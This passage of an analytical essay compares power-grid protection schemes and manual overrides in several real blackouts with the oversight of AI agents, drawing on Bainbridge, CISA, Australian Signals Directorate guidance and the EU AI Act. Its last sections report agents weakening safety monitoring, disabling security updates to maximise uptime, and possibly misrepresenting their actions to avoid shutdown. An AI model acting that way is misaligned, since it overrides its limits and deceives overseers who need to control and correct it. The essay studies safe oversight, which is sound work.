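In other respects, the comparison understates what agents can do. Singh and colleagues kept only altered tasks on which the original solution failed, so a fixed script that repeated that solution would have failed all of them. GPT-5.5, Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved about three quarters of the altered tasks in the largest set without being told of the change. The Jim Bridger scheme could not change its action based on the voltage in Boise.

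Agents also usually have more time than protection schemes, which often have to rely on a proxy. An agent that works for hours can look for evidence to distinguish between explanations, and can wait before taking a step it can't undo. The Anthropic incidents show that time alone is not enough, since one model investigated and still reached the wrong conclusion. But they also make lack of time a weaker defence for an agent than it often is for a relay.

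### Would adaptive or learned control have done better?

The strongest argument for adaptive control is that several of the grid's fixed rules had become wrong in ways a controller could have measured. Load shedding in Britain would have worked better if the scheme had chosen feeders by their actual net demand. According to Imai and colleagues, the Japanese grid company TEPCO Power Grid was planning a similar approach. Its control centre would recalculate the load-shedding settings from current data and send them to the substations, so that relays did not disconnect feeders that were supplying power.

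This kind of adaptation does not require machine learning. Comparing South Australia's frequency with Victoria's, or measuring the load on the El Centro transformer directly, would have exposed a wrong inference. The second check probably would not have prevented the San Diego blackout by itself. In Wyoming, staff had deliberately disarmed the scheme, so a more adaptive one might also have been inactive.

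Learned control has more to offer where the right action depends on many quantities at once, such as voltage and frequency in Spain. Oelhaf and colleagues explain that machine learning can find complicated boundaries between faults and harmless events and adapt as conditions change, whereas fixed thresholds work poorly when power flows in both directions. Simulations give this argument some support. *Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026) describes a controller that learned by trial and error to redistribute generation and shed load on a standard 39-node test grid. The controller managed frequency and voltage together, and worked for fault locations absent from its training and for demand between 90 and 110 per cent of normal. It also shed much less load than an existing learned controller and tolerated communication delays of up to 0.8 seconds.

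Those conditions were new to the controller but still fairly close to its training. A 10 per cent change in demand is small compared with the changes in the six cases, some of which altered what the measurements meant. The controller also could not connect shunt reactors, which was the action Spain most needed. A delay of 0.8 seconds would have used up nearly half the time in which Spanish frequency fell through every stage of load shedding.

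In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change, though in routine operation rather than an emergency. They trained five controllers to adjust generators and reconnect lines every five minutes on a simulated grid with 36 substations. They then tested the controllers, without further training, on swings in demand 1.4 times as large. A full run lasted 3,000 steps, or about ten days. The controllers had completed every run with the original swings. With the larger swings, they completed 90 per cent of runs when they received uncorrected demand forecasts, 96 per cent when measurements corrected the forecasts, and 98 per cent when they received the true demand.

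The controllers therefore coped well with larger swings, and better information helped without any retraining. The differences in completion are less certain than they look, because the 50 runs of each kind used only ten patterns of demand. The results also do not show that learning was necessary. In the original conditions, a handwritten rule that managed the battery's charge completed every run. It scored 2,952 on the measure used to train the controllers, slightly above their average of 2,913 with the same information about demand. The simulation also left out voltage, reactive power and changes in frequency, which were central to the six cases.

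Most research on learned protection also does not reproduce real grid conditions. Only 16 per cent of the studies that Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed used real-world data, and few tested the effects of noise, missing data or changed operating conditions. Real faults are rare, and some kinds may never be recorded, so a learned relay would have the least training data on the events for which it is most needed.

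The other main objection is that learned controllers are hard to verify. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020) reported a controller that adapted to faults that were not in its training, but acknowledged that control learned by trial and error usually cannot guarantee safety. Testing every case is impossible even for a modest controller. The controllers that Hu and colleagues trained receive 187 inputs. At every step, they choose one of five levels for each of ten generators and one of 60 options for reconnecting lines, which gives about 586 million combinations.

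Formal verification checks a whole range of inputs at once instead of testing them one by one. A program calculates limits on what a neural network can output for any input in that range, and checks that none of those outputs would break a safety rule. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one such program, argues that learned controllers in safety-critical settings need guarantees of this kind because testing alone cannot provide them. But the calculation grows significantly with the size of the grid, according to *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025). That paper proposes a method that combines proofs for small systems with ordinary testing for medium-sized ones.

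A proof also depends on the model of the grid and the range of inputs that engineers give the program. The planners' 1996 model of Idaho lacked the generators' limiters, so a controller with a valid proof of safety based on that model could still have failed on 2 July.

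## Manual override in grid schemes and AI agents

No study or proof covers every condition that a grid scheme or an AI agent may meet, so designers usually leave people a way to intervene. A manual override is any human action that arms, blocks, resets, stops or changes the settings of an automatic system. Manual action limited the damage in Idaho on 3 July 1996, but an override helped cause the Wyoming blackout of 2025.

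### Before, during and after an event

Before an event, operators can arm or block a scheme, change its settings, or reduce power flows so that the grid relies less on it. In the night between the two Idaho disturbances, operators lowered the limit on transfers from Oregon to California. Operators often have hours to decide at this stage, but they don't know what will go wrong. During an event they know more about the problem, but they may have only seconds to disconnect customers or switch equipment by hand. Afterwards they reset equipment and restore supply, sometimes using displays with missing or outdated data.

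| Case | Time for manual action | What people could see |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2 July 1996 | About 30 seconds | Every major path within its limit before the fault |
| Idaho, 3 July 1996 | Several minutes | Falling voltage in Boise, as on the day before |
| Southern California, 2011 | 11 minutes | An alarm for Path 44's ordinary limit, but none for the current that would set off the separation scheme |
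| Australia, 2018 | Under eight seconds before South Australia separated | Afterwards, high frequency in Queensland and targets that still assumed exports |
| Great Britain, 2019 | 76 seconds before load shedding | The frequency, but only half-hourly records for most small generators |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 38 seconds during the final voltage rise | A normal 400 kV reading near Granada just before the first large trip |
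| Wyoming, 2025 | Several hours before the switching, six seconds after it | No low-voltage alarm at PacifiCorp, but a severe warning at RC West |

People had several minutes or more before the main damage in only three of these events. In southern California they did not know which limit mattered, and in Wyoming PacifiCorp's analysis wrongly showed no problem. Only the Idaho dispatchers on 3 July had enough time and understood the danger, and only they stopped the disturbance from spreading.

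### Overrides that went wrong during maintenance

An override is a control action and can fail like any other. NERC's *Special Protection Systems Maintenance Precautions* (2011) describes a remedial action scheme (RAS) that tripped generating units while staff were taking it out of service for planned work.

The scheme protected a power station that could become unstable if it lost one transmission line. To isolate the scheme, staff had to operate several blocking switches, which stop the output of one relay from causing an action in another. One switch disarmed the scheme, and another belonged to the line. Staff operated the line's switch first, which made the scheme's logic treat the line as open. The scheme was still armed, so it tripped generating units as if the line had been lost.

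If staff had operated the two switches in the opposite order, the scheme could not have tripped anything when the false signal appeared. The substation needed an unusual sequence, but neither the design drawings nor the field drawings mentioned it. The utility mounted red tags above the switches telling staff to isolate the scheme's outputs before its inputs, and checked its other schemes for the same design. NERC also recommends separate test switches for inputs and outputs, which is the stronger remedy because tags work only if staff read them.

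In August 2017, a maintenance mistake left a scheme unable to respond. According to NERC's *Incorrect Field Modification and RAS Operation Lead to Partial System Collapse* (2018), a crew was replacing a disconnect switch on a 500 kV line, which a temporary bypass kept in service. A field worker assumed that the old switch was open, as it usually is during such work, and changed the position of an auxiliary relay so that the protection would treat the switch as closed. But the switch was already closed, because the crew needed it that way to remove it, so the change produced a false "open" signal. Nobody had checked the switch itself or the labels on the relay.

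The false signal enabled protection for a short section of conductor that should carry no current when the switch is open. It also disabled the part of the RAS that detected the loss of the line, and the owner normally received no indication of this. The line returned to service early on 10 August. By midday its flow had passed the protection's threshold, and the protection tripped the line although there was no fault.

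The RAS was correctly armed to trip three other lines, some generation and large industrial customers. It did not respond as expected, and one of those lines stayed in service until overvoltage protection opened it 58 seconds later. Much of the owner's network separated from the rest of the grid, customers and generators disconnected, and a small island kept running on local generation. The mistake with the blocking switches had tripped generators at once, but the problem with the auxiliary relay had no visible effect for hours.

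### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Automation also tends to make people worse at intervening, as Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers often see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. Both jobs are hard for someone who isn't already controlling the process.

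Taking over from automation requires practice, which operators don't get when the automation works well. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. A skilled operator who has only monitored a process for years may now be inexperienced at controlling it. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, and in manually controlled plants they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn it. Someone who has to take over quickly must act on very little information, probably when the process is behaving unusually and needs more skill than normal.

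After about half an hour, people can no longer keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it, and someone must then notice if the alarm fails. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if engineers installed it because it decides faster and considers more information than a person.

Bainbridge therefore distinguished failures by their speed. If a process can safely continue for several minutes, an operator can work out what is happening. If it fails within seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For failures of intermediate speed, thoroughly practised responses can give the operator more time. Bainbridge recommended regular manual control or simulator training, with an emphasis on general strategies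 because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators rarely have to intervene.

### How well the argument fits the grid cases

The distinction between seconds and minutes fits the cases well. Dispatchers had almost no time to act on 2 July 1996, but the next day they had minutes and succeeded. The first blackout had also given them unplanned practice. By contrast, the operators at the Brownlee plant, who had weakened the voltage support for Boise, received training only afterwards.

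Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm fails. In Wyoming, nobody noticed for five years that the low-voltage alarms were off. In 2011, IID's software also raised no alarm about the risk to the utility's transformers.

Lack of practice does not explain every failure. Spanish operators had made more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage on the morning of the blackout, but they still could not reconnect reactors fast enough. In Wyoming, PacifiCorp's staff followed their manual and disarmed a working scheme, partly to avoid resetting generators. Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, but attributed this to the importance of skill to workers, not to convenience.

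A later response, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), objects that engineers tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability, even though their solutions would not work without it. The events of 3 July 1996 support this, because Idaho Power had no plan for disconnecting customers at low voltage and its dispatchers had to improvise. But the Brownlee operators also improvised and made matters worse. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* used case studies from three fields to test whether technology had solved the problems Bainbridge described. It found that automation had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

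### What a safe override requires

Operators need to see whether a scheme can act. When the Aeolus scheme in Wyoming was no longer armed, the only sign at RC West was a small box on a display. After the 2017 failure, NERC advised owners to consider an alarm for any accidental blocking of part of a scheme. The display also has to match the equipment's actual state. NERC describes a 230 kV breaker that indicated open although one of its three phases had stuck closed. Staff then opened a disconnect switch, which caused a fault that tripped three generators and all six lines into the station.

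Temporary changes should expire automatically. Suppose a utility raises an arming setpoint for two hours 50 times a year, which leaves the scheme unarmed for 100 hours. If staff forget to restore the setpoint on one of those occasions and nobody notices for 30 days, the scheme is unarmed for another 720 hours. A time limit would prevent most of those extra hours. The system should warn staff before the limit takes effect, because a scheme that re-arms during maintenance could trip generators.

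A time limit on the approval might have prevented the Wyoming blackout, because the switching took place hours after the time studied, when wind generation was much higher. If the approval had expired at the end of the studied hour, PacifiCorp would have needed a new study. A time limit on the setpoint would not have helped, because PacifiCorp still wanted the scheme disarmed when it opened the line.

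Engineers should identify a state in which the grid is safe without a scheme before anyone disables it. At Jim Bridger, operators have to reduce the station's output to 1,300 MW if the whole RAS fails. At Aeolus, PacifiCorp relied on a live calculation to find a safe output, and the calculation was wrong. NERC's *System Protection Review Prior to Disabling Protective Relays* (2014) gives a simpler example from an owner that had reviewed protection before maintenance but not before construction. The owner added a note to its work-order system that a 345 kV busbar must be out of service whenever technicians work on a particular relay that protects it.

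People also need the authority to act without delay, as Idaho Power's dispatchers did on 3 July 1996. In 2011 SDG&E could have disconnected some customers within minutes, but nobody told it to. Australian power stations had reason to fear penalties if they departed from their targets, even when frequency was too high. Authority is of little use if equipment trips before operators can act. The investigators of the 2011 blackout therefore also recommended reviewing overload relay settings to give operators more time, according to Electricity Forum's *FERC-NERC blackout report calls for improved planning*.

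Restoration needs more coordination. In Wyoming, PacifiCorp twice re-energised a neighbour's network without warning. But staff on site should be able to reset equipment without a specialist once the cause has gone. Drivers of some British trains could not do this in 2019. A difficult reset can also encourage people to disable protection in advance, as PacifiCorp did at Aeolus.

### Why stopping is not always safe

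When someone stops an automatic system, the process it was controlling continues. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, but pointed out that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead. A power grid also has to be stabilised. Disarming a RAS stops it from tripping generators unnecessarily, but leaves the grid exposed to the failure the scheme was meant to contain.

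Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can also cause problems. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer records to a new database and deleting each old copy as it goes. If someone stops it after 60,000, neither database is complete, and programs that rely on either one may fail. Staff need a way to finish the transfer or reverse it.

A safe way to stop a system is worth preparing because it lets people act on weaker evidence of harm. Let p be the probability that the system is doing something harmful, H the harm if it continues, and S the harm caused by stopping it. If stopping would prevent all of H, it reduces expected harm when p is greater than S / H. When H is 100 and an abrupt stop causes harm of 20, people should stop the system once they think there is more than a 20 per cent chance that it is doing something harmful. A tested procedure that reduces S to 2 lowers the threshold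 to 2 per cent.

In Wyoming, PacifiCorp could have postponed the switching with little downside, so RC West's warning was worth acting on even though its software had raised many false alarms in the area.

### Official guidance for AI systems

Government agencies now give similar advice about AI in systems that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, advises owners to limit how far AI can control such equipment without a person involved, and to have a way of returning to conventional automation or manual control. It also says that large language models, the kind of AI behind most agents, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

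CISA also repeats some of Bainbridge's concerns, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. Losing those skills weakens manual control as a fallback unless staff practise it. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or what they can see, hear and feel.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from five countries published in May, deals specifically with agents. It advises organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The table compares both sets of guidance with the requirements for grid overrides.

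| Requirement | Official advice | Difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible status | Monitor internal processes as well as outputs, and prevent agents from writing to their own logs | Logs can be very long, and tools may act outside the monitored system |
| Changes that expire | Issue credentials only when an agent needs them, and put time limits on delegated authority | Agents may start other agents that operators cannot see |
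| Studied safe state | Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and keep a version known to work | Some actions, such as sending an email, are hard to undo |
| Authority to act | Let people interrupt a task, and have them decide in advance which actions need approval | Agents may work faster than people can monitor |
| Simple reset | Plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system | Staff may have lost the skills to work without it |

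People cannot realistically approve everything an agent does. If an agent takes 600 actions in an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. If only 12 of those actions are hard to reverse, the person can check just those, spend two minutes on each, and finish in 24 minutes. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. This works only if the agent can wait. An agent that had to respond to a fault within a second would need automatic limits instead.

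The guidance differs from Bainbridge on one point. Both documents recommend systems that fail gracefully, and the Australian Signals Directorate wants agents to keep partly working when some of their functions fail. Bainbridge thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a gradual decline is hard to notice. A system can meet both aims if it raises a clear alarm whenever it starts working in a reduced state.

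### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The two guidance documents are advisory, but the European Union will make human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems. The AI Act's oversight rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state".

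The grid cases suggest that the last requirement will be the hardest to meet. The article does not define a safe state or specify how quickly an overseer must be able to act. It says only that oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Engineers would have to work out the safe state for each use, as they did for Jim Bridger.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes AI used as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk. The oversight duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for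 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The same amendment clarified that a system counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant only for automation, efficiency or better performance do not qualify. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the resulting category in the Commission's draft guidelines as narrow. An AI version of a RAS would probably qualify if it was meant to prevent dangerous failures, but an agent that schedules maintenance to save money probably would not, even though the Wyoming blackout began with planned maintenance.

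### Relays cannot reinterpret an instruction

Opening a blocking switch has a fixed effect on a relay, even if staff misunderstand that effect. An AI agent usually receives instructions in ordinary language and has to interpret what they allow. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. The Directorate had warned of similar risks in an August 2026 notice about another incident, and recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions.

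Relays and AI agents also differ in how their reports can be wrong. A stuck contact can give a false reading, as it did on the 230 kV breaker, but the error does not depend on whether someone is about to switch the equipment off. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained. A person who approves an action based only on the agent's description may therefore be approving something other than what it describes.

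For this reason, an agent's statement that it has stopped is weak evidence that it has. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with the logs. A dependable override should also work from outside the agent, for example by revoking its credentials or disconnecting it from the network. Except where a particular sequence is essential, Bainbridge preferred to catch human errors by checking the effects of actions, because such checks do not assume that a person will follow a particular strategy. These checks are useful for agents too. One that blocks any deletion of audit records, for instance, works however the agent tries to delete them.

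Unlike relays, agents can pause and ask. The scheme with the misordered blocking switches could not ask whether the line was open. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. That helps only if the agent recognises its uncertainty, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely checked its mistaken assumption in the incident that Anthropic assessed.
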